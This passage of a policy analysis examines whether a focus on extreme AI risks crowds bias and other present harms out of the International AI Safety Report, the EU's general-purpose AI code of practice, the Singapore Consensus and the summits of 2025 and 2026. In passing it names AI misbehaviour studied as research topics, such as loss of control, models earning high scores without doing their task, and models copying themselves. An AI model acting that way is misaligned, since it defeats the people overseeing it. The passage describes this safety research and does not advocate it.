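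On extreme risks, Vaishnaw praises tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments by developers to add safeguards once a model reaches a set threshold, and he warns that the world's systems for managing AI risk are still immature. But he also calls for inclusion and fair access to computing power, ties safety to whether institutions are ready for AI, and asks for responsible openness of AI models.

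Access to computing power was the main subject of the 2025 section on the research divide. When the minister asked for attention to this subject, Bengio had just dropped it from the Report, which was about to be presented at a summit hosted by the minister's government. The 2026 edition still covers part of what the minister wanted, in a section on open-weight models that notes their benefits for people and organisations with few resources.

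The two men also use "safety" differently. Bengio applies it to harm from what advanced AI can do, while Vaishnaw includes the harm of being left without AI. A clinic in rural Bihar with no useful AI system in its patients' language has a safety problem under Vaishnaw's definition, but hardly one under Bengio's. Vaishnaw's definition is closer to what many governments want from AI policy, but it is so broad that almost any development goal could count, and a team of 33 writers could not review all of that every year.

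### The case for a narrow report and the case against it

The strongest arguments for a narrow report are speed and independence. Pouget and colleagues, who proposed such a report alongside a broader UN one, pointed out that independent scientists can include forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to politicise if they helped draft the report. The 2026 edition, for example, includes four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress.

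A narrow report can also influence institutions that had no part in it. Pouget and colleagues cite the 2006 Stern Review, which the UK government commissioned to analyse the economics of climate change. The UN later drew on it because it was good, without any formal arrangement. A shorter report may be more likely to have this kind of influence, since busy officials are more likely to read it. The conclusion starts on page 146 in the 2026 edition, compared with page 214 in the 2025 edition.

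The seven risks that appear in both editions had 49 pages in 2025 and 44 in 2026, so dropping other subjects did not give them more room. The sections on biological weapons and loss of control each lost two pages. The page counts therefore don't support another common argument for a narrow scope, that it allows more depth. The writers may still have used the pages better in 2026, when they had a year of new research to draw on.

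The main argument against a narrow report is that readers will take it for a complete one. An official who finds no section on bias in the International AI Safety Report may conclude that experts no longer consider bias serious. Bengio and colleagues warn that their chapter on risks is "not an exhaustive survey", but few readers look for such caveats. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow scope to frustrate countries including China and France, as well as poorer ones. They wrote that without the support of such countries, the findings might not lead to strong global action.

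A second problem is that evidence goes out of date. The 2025 section on bias describes research from 2024 and earlier, on models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may be less biased, or biased in ways that are harder to notice, but readers who consult the Report on this question will find only the 2025 section.

Separating the risks also hides trade-offs between them. The 2025 edition discussed how making a model fairer can conflict with its accuracy, its efficiency and the privacy of the people in its data. Safeguards against misuse can involve similar trade-offs. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention that developers could identify fakes by logging everything their systems produce, and acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns. The 2026 edition has no section on privacy, so it gives governments little help in weighing those concerns.

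The last two problems could be solved without returning to the 2025 format. Six more pages would have been enough to give each missing subject one page, with the most important new findings and a reference to a fuller source.

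## The EU code of practice and the Singapore Consensus

The Report places no duties on anyone. In 2025, two other expert groups, both including Yoshua Bengio, turned lists of AI risks into more practical documents. One wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. The other wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. The code is the better test of whether safety-first framing crowds other concerns out of rules, because its drafters published four versions in eight months and changed where discrimination appeared from one version to another.

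### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act gives extra duties to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can add other models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

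The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk, which has three parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
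- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that trains a model to the firms that build products on it.

The definition mentions fundamental rights, so discrimination can in principle be a systemic risk. A question-and-answer text reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024) gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example, alongside chemical and biological weapons.

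The word "specific" makes this less certain. It may take a very capable model to help a novice make a pathogen, but a crude program can reject job applicants because of their names. If a risk must come from abilities that only the best models have, discrimination may not qualify. Most of the later dispute was about how to read this part of the definition.

### From the first draft to the final text

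The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. About 1,000 stakeholders attended the opening meeting in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics and other individual experts, 21% came from industry and 4% from companies that provide models, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. These shares understate the providers' access, because the chairs also held separate workshops for them.

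| Version | Main list of risks | Other risks to consider | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Further risks, such as those to public health | Main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Privacy, sexual abuse material, infrastructure, the environment | Main list |
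| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and privacy; the environment; democratic processes | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four as in March | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Case by case |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the six risks named in the first draft. Rights groups were already unhappy with that draft. In a submission to the drafters, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the draft listed discrimination last and treated it narrowly, and that it left out privacy and sexually abusive content altogether (CDT, 2024). No version of the code included privacy in its main list.

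In the second draft, the chairs said they had chosen the main risks by looking for harm that spreads quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do great damage. A cyberattack on a power grid meets all of these criteria. Biased hiring meets them less well, since its harm usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions. The chairs still kept discrimination on the main list in that draft, so the criteria did not require them to remove it in March.

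Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes the change in the third draft, which left only four risks that companies had to assess. The final safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, kept those four but strengthened the procedure for the rest. A company that signs the code must now take these steps:

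1. It lists the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic, using five broad types. These include risks to fundamental rights, as ALLAI (2025) also notes.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic risks of this particular model.
4. It adds the four specified risks, whatever it decided about the others.

The company must then write scenarios for every risk it has identified, analyse each one, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before it puts the model on the market.

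If hundreds of employers used one company's model to screen job applications, the second draft would have required the company to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft would have let it ignore the subject. The final text partly restores the requirement. The company has to examine whether its model could discriminate on a large scale, but it makes the first judgement on whether that is a systemic risk. If it concludes that it is, it has to put discrimination through the same process as biological weapons.

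The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to a wider group of general-purpose models. Its coverage of copyright makes it broader than the Report's 2026 edition. Publishers still thought the copyright rules were too weak. A representative of News Media Europe told Euronews (2025) that asking AI companies for "best efforts" was not good enough when the law requires them to have lawful access.

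### The objections to the third draft

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) shows that companies had to define an unacceptable level for every risk on the main list, but for an optional risk only if they chose to include it. Outside assessors had to check only the risks that the company had identified, so a company that overlooked discrimination could pass an independent assessment without anyone checking for it.

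About sixteen organisations and individuals made similar objections in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Signatories of the letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online. They complained that the drafters had also made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images optional subjects.

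The Future Society, a think tank, also signed the letter, and a month later one of its staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus. At least some people who work on the safety of advanced AI did not see fundamental rights as a competing cause.

Some politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also protested, including the European Parliament's lead negotiators and a representative of Spain, which held the presidency of the EU's Council during the final negotiations. According to the joint letter, they argued that the definition of systemic risk needed no further narrowing. Their view is good evidence of what the negotiators wanted, but the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" was in the text they had agreed.

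### The drafters' reasons

The joint letter answers three arguments for the third draft. One was that the code would be easy to comply with if it built on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". These frameworks are the companies' own plans for managing severe risks. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited did little to address human rights or child sexual abuse, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. This reply is strong, because a code that covers only what companies already do adds little on the subjects they have neglected.

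Another argument was that risks to rights appear more clearly in finished products than in the models they are built on. A bank's lending program, for example, decides on real applicants, while the model inside it can do many other things. The signatories answered that pre-training and later adjustments to a model affect how it treats people, and that under the Act, the model's provider is expected to assess systemic risks even when other companies also have duties. Both sides have a point, since a developer can test whether its model rates identical CVs differently when the names change, but only the bank knows how it uses the score.

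The legal argument was that systemic risks must arise from high-impact capabilities. CDT replied with research on dialect, which found that larger models could be more prejudiced against African American English even though they understood it better. If that pattern is general, discrimination can grow with a model's abilities and would count as a systemic risk even under this narrow reading. However, the research covered only one form of bias in models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't establish whether the pattern holds for newer models.

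CDT also argued that a model's reach matters as much as its capabilities. A modest bias in a model that thousands of firms build on can affect far more people than a severe bias in one firm's software. The Act partly supports this argument, because its definition mentions reach, but only in addition to the requirement about capabilities.

### What other EU law covers

The chairs acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but wrote that other parts of the AI Act and other laws addressed them better. CDT reviewed these laws one at a time.

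| Law | What it offers | Gap according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Risk management and checks for bias in data | They apply to certain products, whose makers usually can't redesign the model inside |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | Regulators judge case by case whether the law applies to a model |
| Digital Services Act | Assessments of risks to fundamental rights | It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
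| Digital Markets Act | Duties for dominant "gatekeeper" companies | Some model providers are not gatekeepers, and the duties include no assessment of rights |

For example, the high-risk rules require a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model to deal with bias, but the firm may know little about the data used to train the model. The third draft required the model's developer to document its measures for detecting bias, but not to show them to the firm.

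CDT's analysis found gaps in these laws but did not show that they offer little protection. EU equality law also forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use AI. Companies had far fewer legal duties on loss of control, so the drafters had some reason to concentrate on it. But their argument depended on the other rules taking effect, and the EU has since delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, the small firm's applicants have less protection than the drafters assumed.

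### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a few weeks after the Commission published the final code on 10 July. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. A company may decline to sign and show in another way that it complies with the Act, and signing does not in itself prove compliance.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By December 2026, the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months, which is too short a time to show how it would treat a company that considered discrimination and decided that its model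 posed no systemic risk of it.

The strength of the final text could depend on this decision. If the Commission's AI Office asks companies to justify their lists, the case-by-case procedure could come close to a compulsory assessment. If it checks only the four specified risks, fundamental rights will in practice be optional again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may also indicate what other countries will expect of developers, so the EU's practice could affect people elsewhere.

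### How the Report is connected to the code

The Report could be linked to another document in three ways: the other document could cite it, some of the same people could have written both, or the Report could have influenced the other document. Demonstrating influence requires evidence that the other document would have been different without the Report. Citations and shared authors are easy to find, and critics or admirers of the Report can easily mistake them for influence.

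The second draft of the code cites the Report. In selecting risks, the chairs considered, among other things, whether major international documents sufficiently recognised a risk, and they listed the Report's interim version as one of four examples of such documents. That version had sections on bias and privacy, so this consideration favoured keeping discrimination on the main list.

The Report's full edition came out in January 2025, between the second and third drafts, and described biased output as a well-established harm. Six weeks later, the chairs made it optional to assess discrimination as a risk. Following the Report on this point would have meant leaving discrimination's status unchanged, so rights groups cited the Report against them. The joint letter quoted its passage on established harms, and CDT noted that the Report listed privacy and environmental risks as systemic.

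CDT's use of "systemic" is open to objection, because a risk can be systemic in the Report's sense without meeting the EU's definition. But the AI Act also requires the code's drafters to take international approaches into account, which made the Report relevant regardless of what it called these risks.

The final text requires a company listing possible risks to consider relevant information from the AI Office, an EU panel of independent experts, and initiatives the office has endorsed, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. These instructions don't name the Report, but the office could endorse it too.

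The code and the Report also share authors. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of that group, and Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, had both worked on the Report. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment, whose work was closer to the choice of risks. All the chairs presented the drafts together, so Bengio shares responsibility for them. The drafts don't record who wanted to move discrimination.

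The Report has not been shown to have influenced the change that critics most disliked, and the timing suggests that it did not. It could have more influence in future, because the AI Office has to review the code regularly. If the code's next drafters again ask which risks international documents recognise, they will find that the Report's 2026 edition has a section on loss of control but none on bias.

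### Whether discrimination was crowded out of the code

The safety chapter meets the test of adoption. Its compulsory list covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Three of these are extreme risks in the usual sense, while manipulation is closer to present harms because it includes large-scale election interference.

The second draft of the code guaranteed an assessment of discrimination risks, but the final version does not. Discrimination is still better covered than it was before August 2025, because companies that provide the most capable models now have a duty to consider risks to fundamental rights. The draft never bound anyone, so dropping the guarantee removed no existing rule, but the proposal would have given people more protection than they got.

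The evidence on cause is better here than for the Bletchley summit because the drafters gave their reasons. They wanted to build on the companies' safety frameworks, most of which were written around severe risks from advanced AI. Keeping those risks in the code therefore extended work the companies had already begun, while covering discrimination would have required new work. Safety-first framing could plausibly exclude a concern from a rule in this way without anyone intending it.

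Pressure from companies is a rival explanation. The joint letter's signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. Companies that simply wanted fewer duties would also have had reason to oppose the rules on extreme risks, yet those rules stayed. But companies may have fought hardest against duties they were not already meeting, in which case the framing and the lobbying would have shaped the list together. The drafters' narrow reading of the Act could also have produced the same list without either. The code is the strongest case so far for crowding out in rules, but the final text reversed part of the loss, and the cause remains uncertain.

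### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for research on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) resulted from the meeting and was published on 8 May. A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft, and the participants commented on it in several rounds. The committee included Bengio, Max Tegmark of MIT, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

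The contributors also included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several national AI safety institutes. An official from the EU's AI Office took part, as did Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of Bengio's working group on the code. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

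Tegmark and colleagues sort the research into three areas:

| Area | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely and how severe a harm is | Studies that compare what people can do with and without AI help; tests for loss of control |
| Development | Build systems that behave as people intend | Preventing a system from earning high scores without doing its task; making safeguards harder to remove |
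| Control | Monitor systems after release and intervene if needed | Off-switches; methods by which weaker systems can oversee stronger ones |

The areas are meant to back each other up. A developer might test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, train it to refuse harmful requests, and then monitor conversations in case someone gets past the training. Tegmark and colleagues call this "defence in depth". They also propose research on making society more resilient to AI-enabled disruption.

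The section on control includes Bengio's own "Scientist AI" proposal. This is unsurprising, since he helped plan the document, but it means he had an interest in part of the list.

### What the Consensus leaves out

Tegmark and colleagues cover only technical research, not policy, though they state that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. They therefore leave out some questions that matter greatly to critics of safety-first policy, such as whether competition law can stop a few developers from dominating the market.

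The Singapore Consensus briefly mentions several present harms, including those related to labour, inequality, market concentration, privacy and mental health, in a paragraph on field tests, which measure how AI affects people in real settings. Neither discrimination nor AI's energy use is a priority in its own right. A funding agency that based a call for proposals on its list of priorities would find a whole section on assessing loss of control, but would have to work out for itself what research on bias to support.

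The Singapore Consensus is less one-sided in the methods it recommends than in the dangers it describes, because some of the methods would be useful for both kinds of risk. For instance, it calls for better ways to trace a model's behaviour back to examples in its training data. It discusses these mainly as a way to find the source of harmful behaviour such as resisting control, but a researcher could also use them to find out why a model favours applicants with certain names. Better audits and more precise measurements would also help people who study discrimination.

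The Singapore Consensus may have selected its topics partly to encourage cooperation. It looks for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would want to share, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Competing AI companies and governments can all benefit from knowing that a new model helps criminals. They would probably find it harder to agree on privacy or freedom of expression, because national laws on these subjects differ. A group that wanted American and Chinese researchers to sign the same list had a reason to avoid such subjects, even if it thought them serious.

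### How much the Consensus owes to the Report

The Consensus has all three kinds of link to the Report. Tegmark and colleagues write that the Consensus "builds on" the Report, and they cite it throughout. Bengio and Russell worked on both, as did Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, two of the writing coordinators. The Report also demonstrably influenced the Consensus, whose writers say that the Report's 2025 edition inspired their structure and match each of their three areas to one of its sections.

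The Singapore Consensus took its structure from the Report but left out much of the content. For example, it did not include bias, privacy or the environment as research areas. Like the EU code, it covers a narrower set of risks than the Report did. Bengio narrowed the Report itself only in the following edition, so the Report's scope can't explain these choices.

The title and scope of the Singapore Consensus put safety first, but nothing in the document shows that other research lost support because of it. It allocates no money, and it did not replace an earlier list that gave discrimination a larger place. Governments and foundations could still use it to move funds from one field to another. To detect that, researchers would need grant records from before and after May 2025, including spending on fairness and privacy, and some sign that the officials who made the grants relied on the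 Consensus.

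## The turn to security and growth, 2025 to 2026

The EU's code and the Singapore Consensus came out in a year when many governments were losing interest in AI safety. From February 2025, several that had met at Bletchley to discuss extreme risks turned to economic growth and national security instead. This shift makes it possible to test the crowding-out claim. If attention to extreme risks had been holding back work on bias, rights and labour, that work should have grown when the attention moved elsewhere. If both declined together, a shared cause is more likely, such as a new government or competition for investment.

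If work on discrimination grew after governments turned away from safety, that would be stronger evidence for crowding out than a lack of growth would be against it. A government that has neglected discrimination for two years may have no specialists left to resume the work when its priorities change, so the damage could continue after the focus on safety ends.

### The Paris summit

Participants from more than 100 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, where Bengio presented the first full edition of the Report. The summit's closing statement has six priorities. Four match critics' earlier complaints about Bletchley: unequal access to AI, market concentration, the future of work, and AI's effect on the planet. A fifth includes "safe" in a list of seven adjectives ("open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"), and the sixth is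 international cooperation.

For some of the priorities, the signatories welcomed new institutions, including an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and working conditions. They noted that no earlier summit had discussed AI and energy. The summit gave more attention to labour, the environment and market power and less to safety, as the crowding-out claim would predict for a programme with limited hours.

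Bias and privacy did not gain attention as talk of extinction declined. The countries at Bletchley had named both, but the words "bias", "privacy" and "discrimination" do not appear in the Paris statement. Its signatories refer more generally to human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection.

Most of the attention that safety lost went to growth. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, and that companies promised another €150 billion over five years. French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe would "simplify" its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The gains for workers and the climate, a network to study jobs and an energy observatory, were modest by comparison.

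Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The US and the UK refused. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text did not deal properly with national security and was too vague about global governance. Neither government's main public objection was to the passages on jobs or energy.

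Although the Report came out in time for the summit, the statement doesn't mention it. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel, which did not yet exist.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, which UK Parliament (2025) published, he wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications.

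Those risks included biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, so some present harms gained staff. Kyle kept crimes, whether extreme or everyday, within the institute's new remit, including fraud that uses cloned voices. He excluded discrimination, such as a biased model refusing a pensioner a loan, which is usually a matter for civil law and often unintended.

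It is less clear how much work on bias the institute gave up. In 2023 the government promised that the institute would examine social harms, including bias, and Kraus describes the new policy as a retreat from that pledge. But Kyle told MPs in a parliamentary statement that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Both accounts could be true if the institute never put many people on bias, since the renaming would then have dropped the promise without closing a programme.

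Kyle also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, citing the fairness innovation challenge as an example (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This is the familiar argument that different institutions divide the work. Testing it would require comparing the programme's money and staff with those of the institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce. Kyle's statement doesn't show that the fairness programme grew to cover work the institute would drop.

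Of the events of 2025, the renaming comes closest to a case of framing crowding out other concerns, because the minister used the word "security" to explain why bias did not belong in the institute's work. His distinction between scientists and politicians, which he used to describe the staff, is weaker than it sounds. Deciding how much help with chemistry a chatbot may give also involves a judgement about acceptable risk, and researchers can measure whether a model rates identical CVs differently without deciding what the law should do about it.

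Other motives are plausible too. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI for economic growth. Vance had also attacked "ideological bias" in AI in Paris that week, and a British minister who wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to distance the institute from that argument. The timing is consistent with this motive, but no published document shows that the Americans asked for the change or that Kyle made it for their benefit.

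The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It still houses most of the Report's secretariat. Its minister publicly ruled out a focus on bias in 2025, and in the following months Bengio planned the second edition and dropped the section on bias. The rules left that decision to him, not the institute, and nothing published links it to the minister's statement.

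### The American institute and the attack on "so-called safety"

A few months later, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus reports that its new tasks included protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Under Biden, the institute was also supposed to write guidance on discrimination and privacy, but the Trump administration's other decisions made federal guidance on discrimination unlikely.

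The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. The plan kept a place for extreme risks in federal policy while singling out bias and the environment for removal.

The administration gave its own reason for this, though a critic might see it as safety surviving at the expense of work on bias. Many Republicans believed that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". On this view, testing a model for racial bias and testing it for help with weapons were part of the same suspect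 project. Kraus thinks this aversion may have made the administration suspicious of every discussion of AI risk, even when only a small part of it touched on race or climate.

The political link between bias and extreme risks therefore hurt both causes. Extreme risks lost some support because opponents associated them with bias, which is the reverse of what the crowding-out claim describes. Bias lost ground for reasons other than officials being too busy with extinction.

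This gave people who worked on extreme risks a reason to drop bias from their agenda, however much they cared about it. An institute that works only on weapons and hacking is harder to accuse of censorship. If several institutions reasoned this way, the choices of safety bodies would leave fewer places to work on discrimination, although hostile politicians would be the original cause. The British renaming is consistent with this account, but also with the other explanations for it. The strategy also had limits, since the US declined to back the Report's second edition even though that edition had no section on bias.

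Congress meanwhile considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. Such a ban would have affected laws on both discrimination and frontier models. In 2024, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed one of the most important state laws, which deals with discrimination by AI systems, but by August 2025 he supported a federal moratorium. States kept passing laws, including a Utah law on mental health chatbots, so protections against present harms continued to grow in some places.

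### The G7 statement of 2025

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a Statement on AI for Prosperity at their summit in Alberta in June 2025. The statement does not contain the word "safety". Kraus also examined its content, which matters because a word count alone is a poor measure. The leaders' main worries were AI's effect on power grids and the risk that some people or countries would miss out on the technology. They did not mention deepfake fraud or AI-aided biological weapons. An annex explained how to help small firms adopt AI.

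Earlier G7 texts had usually included both kinds of concern or neither. In 2018, leaders promised to encourage companies to deal with "safety, gender and other biases and potential misuse". In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the G7 drew up a code of conduct that included tests for biological threats and for models that might copy themselves, along with respect for intellectual property. Both kinds of risk largely disappeared from the 2025 statement. Over those seven years, the G7's interest in extreme risks mostly rose and fell with its interest in bias, which is hard to reconcile with a simple competition between the two.

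American influence probably explains part of the change. In February, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had all signed the Paris statement, which covered rights, working conditions and market concentration. Four months later they joined a G7 text that contained little on these subjects. The US and the UK also had to agree to that text. A G7 statement needs the consent of every member, so one government that objects to a subject can keep it out.

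But Kraus shows that the turn began before Trump returned to office. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed expanding the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. Lobbying and national competition worked together, since a minister who wanted a French rival to OpenAI had good reason to listen to Mistral, which might become one.

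Kraus also attributes the retreat to companies earning substantial revenue from AI and armies finding uses for it. In 2025, NATO published a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted that this would involve some risks. Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety rules, and his article argues against the retreat as well as describing it. Even so, some of his evidence concerns present harms. For example, technology companies promised at Munich in 2024 to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference produced no replacement.

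### The Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, two weeks after the second edition of the Report was published. The participants organised their declaration around seven themes, called *chakras*. India's Ministry of External Affairs has published the text. The right-hand column below matches each theme with either safety or the closest concern that critics expect safety to crowd out.

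| Theme of the Delhi declaration | Closest concern |
|---|---|
| Development of human capital | Labour, mainly as skills |
| Broadening access for social empowerment | Inequality |
| Trustworthiness of AI systems | Safety, and possibly bias |
| Energy efficiency of AI systems | Environment |
| Use of AI in science | None |
| Democratising AI resources | Market power and the research divide |
| Use of AI for economic growth and social good | None |

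One of the seven themes is about whether AI systems can be trusted, and up to four relate to other concerns. By that count, the shift that began in Paris continued. Yet none of the titles mentions rights, discrimination, privacy or the protection of workers. "Human capital" treats workers as people who need training, while the Paris signatories had at least promised to study working conditions. The themes are closer to what India's technology minister had asked for in his foreword to the Report, which was inclusion and access to computing power.

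Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China, the UK and the EU, initially adopted the declaration. Three more joined later. The US had refused the Paris summit's text a year before it accepted the one in Delhi, but its position on international rules had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke in Delhi about "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

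The text was easier for the US to accept. MeriTalk quotes a passage in which the participants stress security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, and notes that this fits the administration's position. The three texts suggest that the US was less likely to sign a document with broad language on rights and market concentration. But this is a small sample, and the hosts also had their own priorities. India, for example, wanted access and development whether or not the US signed.

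### The EU's delay of its high-risk rules

The EU made the largest change to law. In the summer of 2026 it finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws and postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. They cover systems used in areas such as recruitment and lending, and require providers to check their data for bias.

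A company might sell software that ranks job applicants and marks down those with foreign degrees. The AI Act would have required the company to look for that problem, document what it found and manage the risk from August 2026, but this duty now starts 16 months later. An applicant can still sue an employer under equality law, but must first suspect discrimination and then find evidence of it, which the company's documents would have made easier to find.

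On 2 August 2026, the date originally set for the high-risk duties, the Act's transparency rules took effect and the Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The rules on extreme risks therefore kept their timetable, while the main rules on bias were delayed. Of the cases so far, this is the clearest setback for rules on present harms. The delay is not a repeal, but it leaves people without protection they would have had in 2026. The EU's code had also relied on the delayed rules when it left discrimination largely to other laws.

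A safety-first framing is much harder to blame for the loss. Macron and von der Leyen had justified simpler rules by the need to compete, and the Swedish prime minister had called in 2025 for a pause in the Act's rollout. None of them argued that Europe should neglect biased hiring to concentrate on loss of control. In the same period the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, which would have helped victims of many kinds of harm.

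Competition alone should have weakened the frontier rules too, but they survived. One possible explanation is that they had already been in force for a year and apply to a few large companies, most of them American. The high-risk duties would have fallen on thousands of businesses across Europe, including small ones, which gave governments more reason to postpone them. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were also late, which probably contributed to the postponement. On this account, bias became a lower priority because rules against it are expensive for many voters' employers, and this would have happened even without warnings about extinction.

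### The return of safety in 2026

Washington's attitude to extreme risks changed in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. By early May the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to such models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out any licensing requirement.

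Growth remained the usual theme at international meetings. On 2 September the G20 published *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which begins with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth, though it also mentions AI's effects on the workforce. Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington for a three-day summit, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also created a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". The White House statement used "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement used "AI" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

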